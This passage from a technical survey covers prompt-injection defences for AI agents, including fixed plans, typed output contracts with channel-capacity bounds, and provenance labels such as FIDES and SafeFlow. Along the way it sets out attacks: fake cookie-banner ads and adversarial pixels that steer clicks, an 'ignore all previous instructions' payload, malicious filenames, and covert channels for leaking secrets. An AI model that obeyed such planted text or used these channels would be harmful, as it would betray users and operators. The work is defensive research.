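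Foerster and colleagues report that this keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop applications. An undefended agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 15 steps per task, solved 109 tasks at its first attempt. The version with NOVA solved 31 of those 109 tasks (28.4%) at its first attempt and 62 (56.9%) within five attempts. The lower figure is closer to what a user would get, because five attempts help only if there is a way to tell which one succeeded, and an agent can't take back an email it sent by mistake. However, the choice of tasks favours the undefended agent, which might not solve all 109 again.

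The results are better for weak models. UI-TARS, a small open model, solved 60 of OSWorld's 339 automatically scored tasks at the first attempt without NOVA and 51 with it. The paper claims a 19% improvement for small models, but that figure comes from comparing three attempts with NOVA to one without. The NOVA version also used a planner model much larger than UI-TARS, so the architecture was not the only difference.

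Performance seems to depend mostly on the planner. On the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved, three very different reading models had success rates between 65.0% and 68.3% within five attempts. Replacing the planner made far more difference. On a set of 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12 and the weakest planners solved 4. All of these planners date from 2025, and stronger ones may well lose less performance.

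### False readings

NOVA guarantees that no text on the screen can add an instruction to the program. This guarantee is weaker than it would be for an email assistant, because a tool that sends email has a clear effect, while the effect of a click depends on where it lands. When the program calls for a click, the reading model chooses the location, which determines whether the click logs the user in, deletes a file or opens an advertisement.

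Foerster and colleagues exploit this in an attack they call Branch Steering. The attacker feeds the program false readings so that it takes a branch, or acts on a target, that suits the attacker. In their main example, the attacker buys an advertisement and makes it look like a cookie banner. Nearly every plan for a web task includes a step that finds the cookie banner and clicks "accept". The reading model finds the fake one, the program clicks on it, and the browser opens the attacker's site. Advertising networks usually check where an advertisement links to, so the researchers also built a version in which the advertisement leads to a harmless site with laxer checks, where a second fake banner leads to the attacker's site. This works because the program deals with cookie banners again on each new site and has no record of how it got there.

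A second version of the attack changes the pixels of a banner on the drug website. The result looks like random noise to people, but it causes UI-TARS to click on a particular drug when the program requests the link to the natural products database. The model's output justifies the click by describing the drug as a natural product. To compute these pixels, the researchers needed access to the model's weights, which are public for UI-TARS. They also assume throughout that the attacker knows the user's task and can roughly predict the plan.

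What an attacker can gain depends on the plan. The attacker can send the agent to another site, or make the task fail, with only one false reading of something routine. To steal money, the attacker needs a user whose task already involves a transfer, a browser logged in at the right moment, and at least two false readings that fit together, such as one for the recipient field and one for the confirm button. Stealing data requires a plan that both reads and sends something. These conditions rule out most tasks, but perhaps fewer than they seem to, because after a redirect the rest of the program runs on a page the attacker designed, and every later reading may be false.

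Foerster and colleagues tried two ways of checking the readings. The first, DOM Consistency, has another model compare the reading with the page's DOM, the browser's structured list of the elements on a page. For simple image advertisements, the DOM includes the word "Advertisement", which reveals that the cookie banner is fake. But some advertising formats let the advertiser supply HTML, so an attacker can write that part of the DOM to describe the fake as a cookie banner. The second, Multi-Modal Consensus, has another model examine the screenshot, the original instruction and the reading together. This model usually comes from a different company, so that the same trick is less likely to fool both models. The check had trouble telling fake cookie banners from real ones, and it missed the pixel attack entirely because the altered banner looks harmless and the reading seems to fit the instruction.

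| Check | Attack used in the test | Attacks flagged | False alarms on honest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOM Consistency | Fake banner in an image advertisement | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 |
| Multi-Modal Consensus | Fake banner in an HTML advertisement | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 |

With only ten runs, a result of 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate from 26% to 88%. But the researchers had told both checkers to look for exactly this kind of attack, so the results are poor even at the high end. Genuine cookie banners triggered almost all the false alarms. Both checkers are trained models, so they share the weakness of the injection detectors described earlier.

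In the tests, some plans searched only for elements of the type "button". An advertiser who can supply only an image and a link cannot create a button, so the search found nothing and the attack failed. This suggests a better direction, because the limit comes from the advertising format and the browser, and no wording or pattern of pixels can change it.

### A planner that keeps reading

Fixed plans fail on tasks whose next step depends on what the agent finds. AgentSys, built by Wen and colleagues, tries to allow replanning by controlling what stays in the main agent's memory. An ordinary agent rereads every earlier tool result before each decision, which gives an injection many chances to work. In undefended runs with four tool calls, injections in the first result succeeded 60.53% of the time, compared with 15.38% in the second and 5.88% in the third. Part of this drop may be because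 a late injection has fewer remaining steps to hijack.

In AgentSys, the main agent attaches a short form to each tool call. The form lists the fields the agent expects back and their types, for instance a colleague's name and email address as text. The tool's output goes to a newly created worker agent, which sees neither the user's request nor the main agent's history. The worker fills in the form as JSON, and the system discards everything else the worker read. The main agent then sees the completed form and decides what to do next.

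Workers may call further tools. If a call could change something, a validator (another language model) compares it with the user's request and the calls made so far. If the validator rejects the call, the system deletes instruction-like text from the tool's output and the worker tries again, up to a fixed number of times. Wen and colleagues point out that the validator never receives raw tool output. However, it does receive the proposed call's arguments, which the worker writes, so a corrupted worker can still pass some text to it.

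On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys reduced the attack success rate from 30.66% to 0.78%. It completed 64.36% of tasks, about as many as with no defence and more than twice as many as CaMeL in the same test. Wen and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks. One was an instruction to the worker to append an extra entry to whatever data it returned, which raised the success rate to 1.43%. Another used a language model to rewrite the injection after each failure, and succeeded 2.06% of the time overall and 6.94% on the banking tasks. These rates are low, but the designers of the defence chose the attacks, as He and colleagues did for theirs.

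AgentSys cannot provide the guarantee of a fixed plan, because its main agent reads text that a corrupted worker may have written and can respond with any tool call. The form restricts this text less than it appears to, because the code accepts any answer that parses as a JSON object, without checking it against the fields and types that the main agent asked for. Even an answer with the right fields can contain an attack. For example, a worker asked for a name can return "Alice" followed by an order to ignore all previous instructions, and the main agent reads both.

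## Limiting what a reading model can pass on

An output contract is a fixed form that a model's output must match, and it is stricter than the form in AgentSys. Code checks the output before anything else uses it and rejects whatever does not fit. The developer or the planning model sets the form before any model reads the untrusted content, so an attacker cannot influence it. If no field has room for a sentence, a corrupted reading model cannot send one to the planning model.

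### Enforcing the form

*SPA* (2026) describes a design for agents that keep working across many requests. The planning model writes a question for each reading step, and each step has a schema that lists the answer's fields and their types. The reading model's prompt includes an instruction to return one object that matches the schema, with no commentary or extra fields. A corrupted model could ignore this instruction, but the interface the system uses to call the model also restricts the reply to the schema. Such an interface can rule out, at each position, every token that would break the schema. A developer can also let the model write freely and have code check the finished answer.

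The form should let the reading model report that it found no answer, because otherwise the model would have to invent one. If the code rejects an answer and sends the planning model an error message that quotes it, the attacker's text still reaches the planning model. Sending a fixed error code instead prevents this.

*PocketAgents* (2026) applies a contract to agents that examine network records and report whether to block an address. A report that lacks a required field counts as a failure and blocks nothing. The parser still needs allowed ranges for numbers, length limits for every field, and a better marker for where the report begins. The marker matters because an attacker could plant a fake report in the records.

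### Numbers and choices in place of sentences

*Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) generalizes the contract into a method called type-directed privilege separation. The reading agent may pass on only integers, decimals, true/false values and choices from a list the developer wrote. A placeholder can still stand in for text that the planning agent doesn't need to read. The method is for tasks where placeholders alone are not enough, such as fixing a reported bug.

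One argument is that a number cannot contain a command, because a command needs free text. This is true of a single small number, but a series of numbers can spell out text because computers store letters as numbers. For example, `112 97 121` spells "pay". Arrays, which are lists of values, therefore have to stay short.

Jacob and colleagues built an ordinary and a defended version of each of three agents. One of them, a shopping agent, looks for a product that meets the user's request in a simulated store with about 1.2 million items. The researchers added an injection to one review of the right product, claiming that the item was a banned substance and telling the agent to go back and buy something else. In the defended version, a reading agent takes one review at a time and returns two integers that rate how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant the review is. The planning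 agent works from the median of each score and the number of reviews.

The calendar agent arranges meetings by email with someone who may ask for the user's entire calendar. The reading agent sees the emails but not the calendar, and returns a list of proposed time slots from a fixed set. The planning agent sees the slots and the calendar but not the emails. It either accepts a time or has another model write a reply from the user's instruction and a list of new times. A placeholder lets the planning agent add the other person's description of the meeting to the calendar entry without reading it. But if the planning agent reads event descriptions the next time it opens the calendar, it will see that person's text. The tests would not reveal this gap because each one ends with the first meeting.

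The bug-fixing agent works on 247 real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark for programming agents. The reading agent reads the report and a read-only copy of the code, then returns a file's position in a sorted list and the numbers of the faulty lines. Code checks the message and uses the position to look up the file name. The planning agent has to work out the fault from the program, without the report. The injection was an instruction for the agent to create a file called `pipipi.py`.

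The first version of the paper, from September 2025, gives these results:

| Agent and model | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, defended | Task completion, ordinary | Task completion, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Calendar, GPT-4o | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing, Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.3% | 0% | 49.7% | 14.6% |

The zeros follow from the designs, so the tests mainly confirm that the code works. The injections were also fixed texts containing orders for an ordinary agent. An attacker who knew how the defended shopping agent worked would instead ask the reading agent for the lowest possible support score. One such review would barely move the median, but if most of the reviews did this, they would determine it.

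The bug-fixing agent lost more than two thirds of its successful repairs. A line number leaves out the bug report's explanation of what the program ought to do. The defended score also comes from runs in which an injection told the agent not to fix the bug, so the attack may account for part of the loss. In a later revision, the reading agent can use lists of 52 bug categories and 8 roles for a region of code, such as code that depends on the faulty part. With GPT-5.2, the ordinary agent completed 68.3% of tasks and the defended agent 45.0%, so the defended agent kept 66% of the ordinary agent's success rate, compared with 29% before. Both the model and the message changed, so it is unclear which helped.

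### How much gets through

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gives a way to measure how much an attacker can send through a contract. Let D be the set of valid messages, and suppose that code replaces everything else with a single rejection value. The planning model can then receive at most |D| + 1 different inputs, and the capacity in bits is

C ≤ log₂(|D| + 1) per message

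One bit distinguishes two possibilities, and each additional bit doubles that number. The bound holds for any reading model and any attack because it depends only on what the code lets through.

If the shopping agent's two scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, there are 11 × 11 = 121 valid messages, or about 6.9 bits per review. A single character of plain text takes 7 or 8 bits, so the scores cannot carry an instruction. They can still be false, because a false score between 0 and 10 is also valid.

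A small D also limits what an attack can do. Write G(u, m) for what the system does when the planning model receives the user's request u and the message m. The set of allowed outcomes is then

A = { G(u, m) : m is in D, or m is the rejection value }

If the planning model always responds to the same input in the same way, A has at most 122 members, and a developer can try all of them before releasing the agent, which is impossible with free text. A model whose responses vary needs several runs for each input. Unlike the fixed plans that Dongol analyses, a planning model that decides its next step after seeing the answer may still make a different tool call for each answer, and the attacker can choose among those calls.

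The longer an array is, the more information it can carry. An array of n values with v options each can encode vⁿ different messages, or n log₂ v bits. In a file of 1,000 lines, each line number carries about 10 bits, so an array of 50 line numbers can carry about 500 bits, enough for 62 characters of text. In both the bug-fixing and the calendar designs, the reading agent decides how many items to return, so the code needs to set a maximum.

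Code can also remove details that the planning model doesn't need. The calendar agent has 63 one-hour slots in a week. Lists of up to three slots, in any order and with repeats, allow 254,080 messages, or 18 bits. If the code sorts the slots and deletes repeats, 41,728 messages remain, or 15.3 bits. The reduction is much larger for long lists. If lists have no maximum length, the capacity is 63 bits when the code sorts the slots and deletes repeats, and unlimited when it does neither.

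A number without a set range has the same weakness. A 64-bit integer can encode eight characters of text, and some programming languages allow integers of any size. The table of permitted types in Jacob and colleagues' paper includes every integer, so a developer who follows it still has to set a range.

Combining answers in code reduces how much information a reading model can pass on. If the planning model saw every score, a hundred reviews could carry 692 bits. If code calculates the medians, the planning model sees only two medians and the number of reviews. Each median has at most 21 possible values, because it can fall halfway between two scores, so the pair has 441 combinations, or 8.8 bits. Repeated questions increase the amount that can be passed on, since twenty true/false answers allow more than a million combinations.

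### The choices must be safe too

The planning model reads the chosen option as text, so the contract keeps out the attacker's words only if the attacker wrote none of the options. This is easy to get wrong when code builds the list of options from data. Suppose the refund assistant's reading model has to choose the most relevant file from those a buyer uploaded. The buyer can name a file "ignore the policy and refund in full", and that name becomes a valid option.

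Replacing names with numbers helps only if the planning model never looks up the text behind the number. The bug-fixing agent does look it up, because it opens the file that the reading agent selects. If a stranger has added a file containing an injection to the project, the reading agent can get the injection to the bug-fixing agent by sending only that file's number, which takes about 12 bits in a project with 5,000 files. Lists of single words are also risky, because a reading model that can pick twelve words from a set of 2,000 common ones can write a sentence.

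A length limit on free text is a weaker contract, because a short string can still hold an instruction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a coding assistant that learns about outside software only through a strictly formatted description of its functions, for example with names of at most 30 characters. They think an injection is unlikely to survive if the format is strict enough, but `ignore_rules_and_email_keys` has 27 characters and is a legal function name in most programming languages. A 30-character name made of letters, digits and underscores can carry up to 179 bits, and one description may contain many names.

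### Valid but false

For the refund assistant, the shop could let the reading model return only one of four complaint types: minor damage, missing part, unusable, or unclear. The form has no field for an amount. Code takes the price and the account from the order record and applies the shop's own scale, say 15 dollars for minor damage, 30 for a missing part and the full 120 for an unusable item. Unclear cases and rejected answers go to the clerk. The buyer's message can lead to only four outcomes, and no wording can make the code pay 480 dollars or any other amount that isn't on the scale.

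A buyer with a scratched lid can still obtain 120 dollars by getting the reading model to return "unusable". Let t(d) be the correct complaint type and m the value the planning side receives. The contract guarantees that m is in D, whatever the buyer writes and however badly the reading model fails, but it does not guarantee that m = t(d).

How much this matters depends on what the attacker could do without an injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an assistant that collects invoices by asking an isolated model, for each file, whether it is an invoice. An attacker could use an injection to get a file included, but could also do so by submitting a real invoice. Jacob and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that trades shares according to the mood on social media, which many false posts could mislead even if none contained a command. Likewise, a dishonest buyer can write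 that the item is broken. But if the shop relies on the reading model to catch such lies, for instance by comparing the message with a photograph, an injection gains the buyer more than a lie would, and the contract does not prevent this.

### Choosing the form during the task

Developers who write every contract in advance have to foresee every question. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent whose planning model chooses the type of answer when it asks a question. Before the agent sees a page, code hides the parts that strangers may have written, such as reviews and comments, behind labelled boxes. The planning model can pick a box and ask the reading model a question about it, requesting one of five types of answer: true/false, an integer, a decimal, a date or a choice from a list. It still sees the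 site's own menus and buttons, so unlike NOVA's planner, it can change its plan as it goes. The researchers assume that an attacker can make the reading model return any value of the requested type.

The researchers tested three planning models on 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites. Half of the tasks required hidden content. The defended agents completed about as many tasks as undefended ones, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. About 15% of the tasks cost less with the defense, which the researchers attribute to less clutter on the page.

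They also ran 41 kinds of task on GitLab, a site where programmers share code and discuss problems. The agent could still do most of them, but it could not report what new feature someone had requested, because the answer is a sentence. The researchers then let the agent declare a task impossible and ask for text, which the user had to approve before the planning model saw it. The agent then completed as many tasks as it had without the defense, but the protection now depended on the user noticing an injection.

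The contract also covers only text passed through the reading model. If the code fails to hide a comment, the planning model reads it directly. Labelling a site by hand took 15 to 30 rules. When a language model wrote the rules from the page's structure, with all text removed, it left 5.8% of element groups exposed on Booking.com, 8.5% on GitLab and none on Reddit. The labels are therefore part of the trusted base, and automatic labelling is not yet good enough to guarantee protection on every site.

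### Checking text that leaves the system

Some output has to be prose, such as a reply to a customer. The usual control is an output filter, code that searches outgoing text for secrets and blocks any response that contains one. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) report strong results for output filters in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. Most of these researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems.

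They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, with three secrets in it, including a database access ID. A second copy of Gemini wrote attacks to extract them, ten per round, and used the highest-scoring ones to write the next round. The researchers tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. Five single defences failed badly:

| Defence | Round in which it failed |
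|---|---|
| Screening of the user's input | 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's input | 84 |
| Ranking of instructions | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |

The output filter leaked nothing in 500 rounds, either alone or combined with all the other defences. Repeat runs had the same result. Deep and colleagues report a total of 15,000 attacks without a leak, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would make 30,000.

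The filter blocked any response that contained a piece of the system prompt. The researchers detected leaks in nearly the same way, by searching responses for the three secrets, the chatbot's name and any seven consecutive words from the prompt. The filter would therefore have blocked almost anything that counted as a leak, so a score of zero was close to inevitable. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring miss paraphrases, as well as secrets that the model encodes or spells out one character at a time. The experiment cannot show whether any secrets leaked in these forms. The attacker was also unlikely to discover such leaks, because it built on attacks that scored well and an encoded secret scored nothing.

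The claim that only the filter held also needs qualifying. When the researchers combined all the other defences without the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10. A single secret scores 0.30, so no secret left in plain form in that test either.

An exact-match filter guarantees only that one particular string will not leave the system. *AgentSecBench* (2026) recommends also removing the secret from the model's input. Removal protects against more, because a model cannot encode or paraphrase a value it never received. Deep and colleagues also advise keeping secrets out of prompts where possible.

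*The Framing Gap* (2026) uses a better test for leaks. It counts a leak whenever the secret can be recovered from an outgoing call, and it includes an encoding held back from the main tests. An agent built on a small Llama model with SecAlign training still leaked the secret in 32.5% of attacked runs. The leaks stopped when the researchers split the agent into a planner that never saw the hostile page and a reader that never held the secret.

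When a model needs the secret and also has to write freely, code can try to limit how much of the secret gets out. The monitor in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) gives each destination a budget of bits that refills at a set rate. It estimates how much hidden data a message could carry, counting up to 6 bits for each character of base64, a common way to write data as text. Once the budget is empty, it delays or cancels further suspicious messages. A 128-bit key needs 22 such characters, so a budget of 64 bits a day would spread the theft over about two days. But the monitor can only count hidden data that it recognises. A corrupted model can send one bit by choosing whether to end a letter with "Kind regards" or "Best wishes", and neither looks suspicious.

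The shop can avoid most of this problem with its refund assistant by giving up personal replies. The model only has to choose one of four standard letters, and code can fill in the order number and the amount. Each reply then reveals at most two bits of whatever else the model has read, and the model never needs to see the buyer's bank account.

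## Tracking where data came from

An output contract limits the form of a value but not its source. If the refund tool accepts any whole number of dollars, 480 is as valid as 120. Placeholders have the same weakness, because the code that fills in `$VAR$` will insert a stranger's address as readily as a colleague's. To tell the two apart, the code needs a provenance label, which records where a piece of data came from and who may receive it. Code attaches these labels, carries them along as the agent works, and checks them just before a tool runs.

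### How labels combine

In the simplest version, each value x has a trust label i(x), either trusted or untrusted, and a secrecy label c(x), either public or secret. The price in the order record is trusted because the shop's own checkout code wrote it. The buyer's message is untrusted. When a program or a model produces a new value z from x₁, …, xₙ, the new value takes the least trusted and the most secret of their labels:

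i(z) = max( i(x₁), …, i(xₙ) ), where trusted < untrusted

c(z) = max( c(x₁), …, c(xₙ) ), where public < secret

Code usually can't tell which parts of a language model's input influenced its output, so it assumes that all of them did. A summary of ten trusted documents and one stranger's web page is therefore labeled untrusted. A corrupted model can't remove the label, because the code stores it separately from the model's output.

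Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also describe labels that list names. Let W(x) be the set of parties who could have written x, and R(x) the set of people who may read it. Then

W(z) = W(x₁) ∪ … ∪ W(xₙ)

R(z) = R(x₁) ∩ … ∩ R(xₙ)

Anyone who contributed to one source may have influenced the result, but only people who may read every source may read the result.

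The shop can now require that a refund amount come only from the order record, which means W(amount) ⊆ {checkout}. Suppose the model has read the operator's instructions, the clerk's request, the order record and the buyer's message:

| Proposed amount | W(amount) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 120, which code copies from the order record | checkout | Paid |
| 480, which code copies from the buyer's message | buyer | Refused |
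| 300, the average of the two | checkout, buyer | Refused |
| Any number the model types itself | operator, clerk, checkout, buyer | Refused |

Because of the last row, the code rejects 480 dollars whatever the model outputs. It also rejects 120 if the model types the number itself, so the model has to use a placeholder for the price field, which the code then fills in. The same rule protects the bank account.

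The label shows who wrote a value, not whether it is the right value for this refund. The checkout code also wrote the price of somebody else's 480-dollar order, so that price has the same label. The shop therefore needs a rule for the order number too, such as W(order number) ⊆ {operator, clerk}. A planning model that has read only the operator's instructions and the clerk's request can meet this rule.

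The trust half of the scheme goes back to K. J. Biba's 1977 report on integrity in computer systems. Narisetty and colleagues summarise it as two rules. A program that reads data less trusted than itself drops to that data's trust level, and no program may write to anything above its own level. In the refund assistant, the first rule makes the model untrusted once it has read the buyer's message, and the second then stops it from causing a payment. The system needs the first rule to record the contamination and the second to make that record limit what the model can do.

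### A private record and an outside address

Secrecy labels deal with a different attack. Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to answer a supplier's email about a faulty batch of lids. The email contains an injection telling the assistant to add the affected customers' bank details to its reply. Only the shop's staff may read those details, while both the staff and the supplier may read the email. A reply that the model writes after reading both has R = {staff}. The code sends a message only if

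recipients ⊆ R(message)

The supplier is not in R, so the code blocks the reply. It would let the same text go to a colleague. Unlike an output filter, this check doesn't depend on the wording, because the label comes from what the model read. The code therefore also blocks a harmless reply if the model read the bank details but left them out.

Costa and colleagues point out that the secrecy rule alone does not prevent injections. An attacker can still make the agent send a misleading message, as long as the recipients are allowed to read everything that went into it. The trust rule alone lets private data out only when no untrusted text has influenced the decision to send it, so the user presumably wanted to send it. Requiring both rules gives the strongest protection, but it also stops users from deliberately sharing their own private files with outsiders.

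### Keeping one page from tainting the session

Labels tend to spread. After an agent reads one untrusted page, everything it writes is labeled untrusted, and for the rest of the session the code refuses every action that requires trust. When Costa and colleagues tested an ordinary GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, adding label checks cut completion from 93.3% to 20.0% on the messaging tasks and from 98.8% to 37.5% on the banking tasks.

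Researchers at Microsoft built FIDES to reduce this loss. Small programs wrapped around each tool attach labels to the fields of its results. Before a result enters the model's input, code compares each field's label with the session's current label. If a field would make the session less trusted or more secret, the code stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model sees the remaining fields, so it might see when an email arrived but not the body. Willison's design hides all untrusted material this way, whereas FIDES hides a field only if reading it would restrict what the agent can do next.

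When the model uses a variable as an argument, the code replaces the variable with the stored value, which keeps its original label. The decision to call a tool can therefore be trusted even if one of the arguments is not. A developer can require a trusted recipient for a message and still accept an untrusted body. This policy is enough to handle a request to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague.

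Sometimes the model has to know what a variable contains before it can choose the next step. It can open the variable, but the session then takes on the variable's label. It can also have an isolated model answer a question about the contents in a fixed form. FIDES can add the type of the answer to the label, ordered by how much information each type can carry:

yes/no < choice from a list < free text

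A policy can then allow an untrusted yes/no answer where it would block untrusted text. The refund assistant needs this kind of exception. If it pays 15 dollars for minor damage, that amount depends on the buyer's message, so a strict rule would block the payment. The shop can allow an untrusted choice among its four complaint types and still require the price and the account to come from the order record.

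### What the FIDES tests measured

Costa and colleagues ran 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks with and without attacks. Under attack, the ordinary agent with GPT-4o carried out 152 injections when there were no checks. With label checks, neither that agent nor FIDES carried out any. AgentDojo's scoring still counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers dismissed them after inspection. They dismissed such cases when, for example, the code had already blocked the call or the policy allowed the action, as it does for a calendar entry with no other participants.

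The next table shows task completion without attacks, averaged over the benchmark's four settings:

| System | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES, label checks | 50.0% | 60.8% |

The paper emphasises that FIDES completes 8 or 16 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks. But it completes fewer tasks than an agent with no checks, by 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model. Some of these losses are deliberate, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Others are mistakes by the model, which mixed up variable names or fetched untrusted data it didn't need. The smaller loss with o1 suggests that newer models would make fewer such mistakes, but they still couldn't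 complete the tasks that the policy rules out.

The zero is less informative than it looks, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This guaranteed that the labels were correct for those attacks. The test shows that the enforcement works, but a company labeling its own data won't have a list of the attacks in advance.

The policy for payments was also looser than the refund assistant needs. It required the decision to call the payment tool to be trusted but did not check the labels of the arguments. A planning model that had not read the buyer's message could pass the claimed price to the tool in a variable, and the code would pay 480 dollars. The paper's design includes a stricter rule that also checks the arguments, but the benchmark runs did not use it. That rule would presumably have blocked more legitimate tasks, such as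 paying a bill whose amount is in an emailed file.

Costa and colleagues mention a way to make labels spread less. A program looks for the parts of the input that influenced the model's answer, then runs the model again on those parts alone. If the second answer is about as good, it can take the label of the smaller input. They did not use this method in FIDES. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) later announced the release of FIDES in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. The announcement is evidence that FIDES has been adopted, but it doesn't show how well the labels work in practice.

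### A deployed check on web addresses

An agent can leak data just by opening a web page if the address contains private information, as in Dongol's example of the account number. The request may happen in the background, for instance when the agent loads an image, so the user may never notice. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes Safe Url, the company's defence.

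OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites and found it inadequate. Many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses, so an attacker can sometimes send data through a trusted site to an untrusted one. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

Safe Url checks the exact address instead of the site. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that records public web pages and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If the crawler has recorded the address, the agent may open it automatically. If not, the system instructs the agent to try another site, or warns the user that the address may contain information from the conversation. OpenAI applies the same mechanism to pages and bookmarks that its Atlas browser opens, and to searches by its Deep Research agent.

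Checking whether a web address was already public is a provenance test, although it doesn't track labels through the conversation. An address that was public before the agent needed it is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, even if a corrupted model proposed it. The guarantee covers only data in the address, so a page that passes can still contain false claims or an injection.

Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls the check a significant improvement. The post, by a security researcher who reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in 2023, notes that small leaks remain possible through the choice of which known addresses to open. It also notes that addresses the user enters appear to count as safe.

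### What a choice reveals

In general, labels can miss information that a program reveals through its choices. In Dongol's example, a program sends an outsider 1 or 0 depending on the contents of a private note. Both numbers were in the program before it read the note, so both have public labels and pass the secrecy check.

FIDES would catch this particular message. Its model writes the number after reading the secret answer, so the code labels the number as secret too. But an outsider who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which allows for this. Let π be a sequence of steps, s and s′ two possible versions of the private data, and out(π, s) what an outsider observes. Explicit secrecy requires

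out(π, s) = out(π, s′), for every fixed π

If the agent takes the same steps, changing the secrets does not change what the outsider sees. The property does not cover cases where s and s′ lead the agent to take different sequences of steps.

A stronger rule would close this gap by forbidding the agent, once it has read anything secret, from taking any action that outsiders can observe. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive, since an assistant that had opened one private email could then no longer update a public page. They allow the leak, as do many older systems that track data in web browsers and on phones. How much leaks depends on how many choices the attacker controls, since 128 yes/no choices are enough to reveal a 128-bit key.

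CaMeL's designers demonstrated two of these leaks against their own system, according to Narisetty and colleagues, and one used an error that the attacker triggers. If a program stops halfway only when a private note contains a certain word, anyone who can see whether the later steps ran learns whether the note contains it.

### Wrong labels at the source

The combination rule preserves the labels the data starts with, including wrong ones. Suppose the clerk copies the buyer's whole message into the request. The system trusts the clerk's text, so it also trusts the claim of 480 dollars. If the rule requires only that the amount be trusted, the system would pay it. If the rule allows only amounts from the checkout code, the system would still refuse, because the number came through the clerk. More specific labels limit the damage, but an attacker could still use an injection in the pasted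 text to misuse any tool that text from the clerk is enough to authorise.

A missing label can be just as dangerous. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES trusts any data a developer forgets to label. It is safer to treat unlabelled data as untrusted and secret by default. A forgotten label then blocks a legitimate task, which someone will probably notice and report, whereas under a permissive default the mistake can go unnoticed until an attacker exploits it.

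Even careful labels can depend on a doubtful judgement about who controls a field. In one of the FIDES tests, the user asked the agent to change a password if any recent bank transaction looked suspicious. The transaction descriptions were labelled untrusted and hidden from the model, but the amounts and dates were labelled trusted. The model treated a large amount as suspicious and changed the password, which the policy allowed. But the sender of an incoming transfer chooses the amount as well as the description, so a stranger could influence the decision just by sending an unusually large payment.

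Secrecy labels involve similar guesses. Costa and colleagues assumed that only an email's sender and recipients were allowed to read it, although somebody may have shared it more widely. They note that a system could upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted after an injection detector passes it, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. The upgraded label would be only as reliable as the detector, even though the code would enforce it perfectly.

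### Labels that a model infers

Many existing agents don't label where their data came from. Narisetty and colleagues note that a monitor added to such an agent has access only to the tools' inputs and outputs, not to how the model turned a stranger's text into a tool argument. The monitor can treat everything the model read as an influence, as FIDES does, or use another model to infer what happened.

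*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach for groups of agents that divide a request among themselves. One agent might read a password file, another rewrite its contents and a third email the result, so that no single step looks harmful. A model reads the original request and assigns labels from a fixed list of seven, such as access to credentials or sending data outside. Code copies the labels along the messages between agents and holds back irreversible actions, such as sending an email, until it has checked the whole path that led to them.

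The rules are deterministic once the labels exist, but the model may assign different labels from one run to the next. A model also reconstructs what each agent was doing from that agent's messages and tool results, which may contain injections.

On four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7% while completing about 91% of legitimate tasks. Dai and colleagues then tried three adaptive attacks:

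| Adaptive attack | No defence | SafeFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the signs that should trigger a label | 85.9% | 23.0% |
| Splitting the harmful task across more agents | 88.0% | 20.9% |
| Disguising the tool or the recipient | 84.1% | 24.5% |

More than a fifth of the attacks still succeeded. Dai and colleagues trace some failures to a missing link between two steps and others to a label the model didn't assign. In either case, the code applies its rules correctly to an incomplete record. The success rate on the fixed attacks also rose from 12.7% to 22.8% when the code passed only three of the seven labels from one agent to the next.

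These figures are not directly comparable with the zero for FIDES. SafeFlow's benchmarks include harmful requests from the user, whom FIDES assumes to be trustworthy, and FIDES's tests did not include adaptive attacks. If FIDES's labels and policy are correct, no model output can get a forbidden action past the check. SafeFlow's protection, however, depends on a model recognising what is dangerous, so it has its own ε, and an attacker can search for requests that raise it.

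## Checking each action before it takes effect

A provenance label protects the system only if code checks it before a tool runs. An action monitor can do this check when it allows or blocks each proposed call according to a policy. It can also work without labels, because a policy can list the calls that a task needs.

### From proposal to effect

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) separates three events in a tool call. The proposal is the model's request, such as a refund of 120 dollars on order 7731. Admission occurs when a control authorises that action. The effect is the change in the outside world, which in this example is the payment service moving the money.

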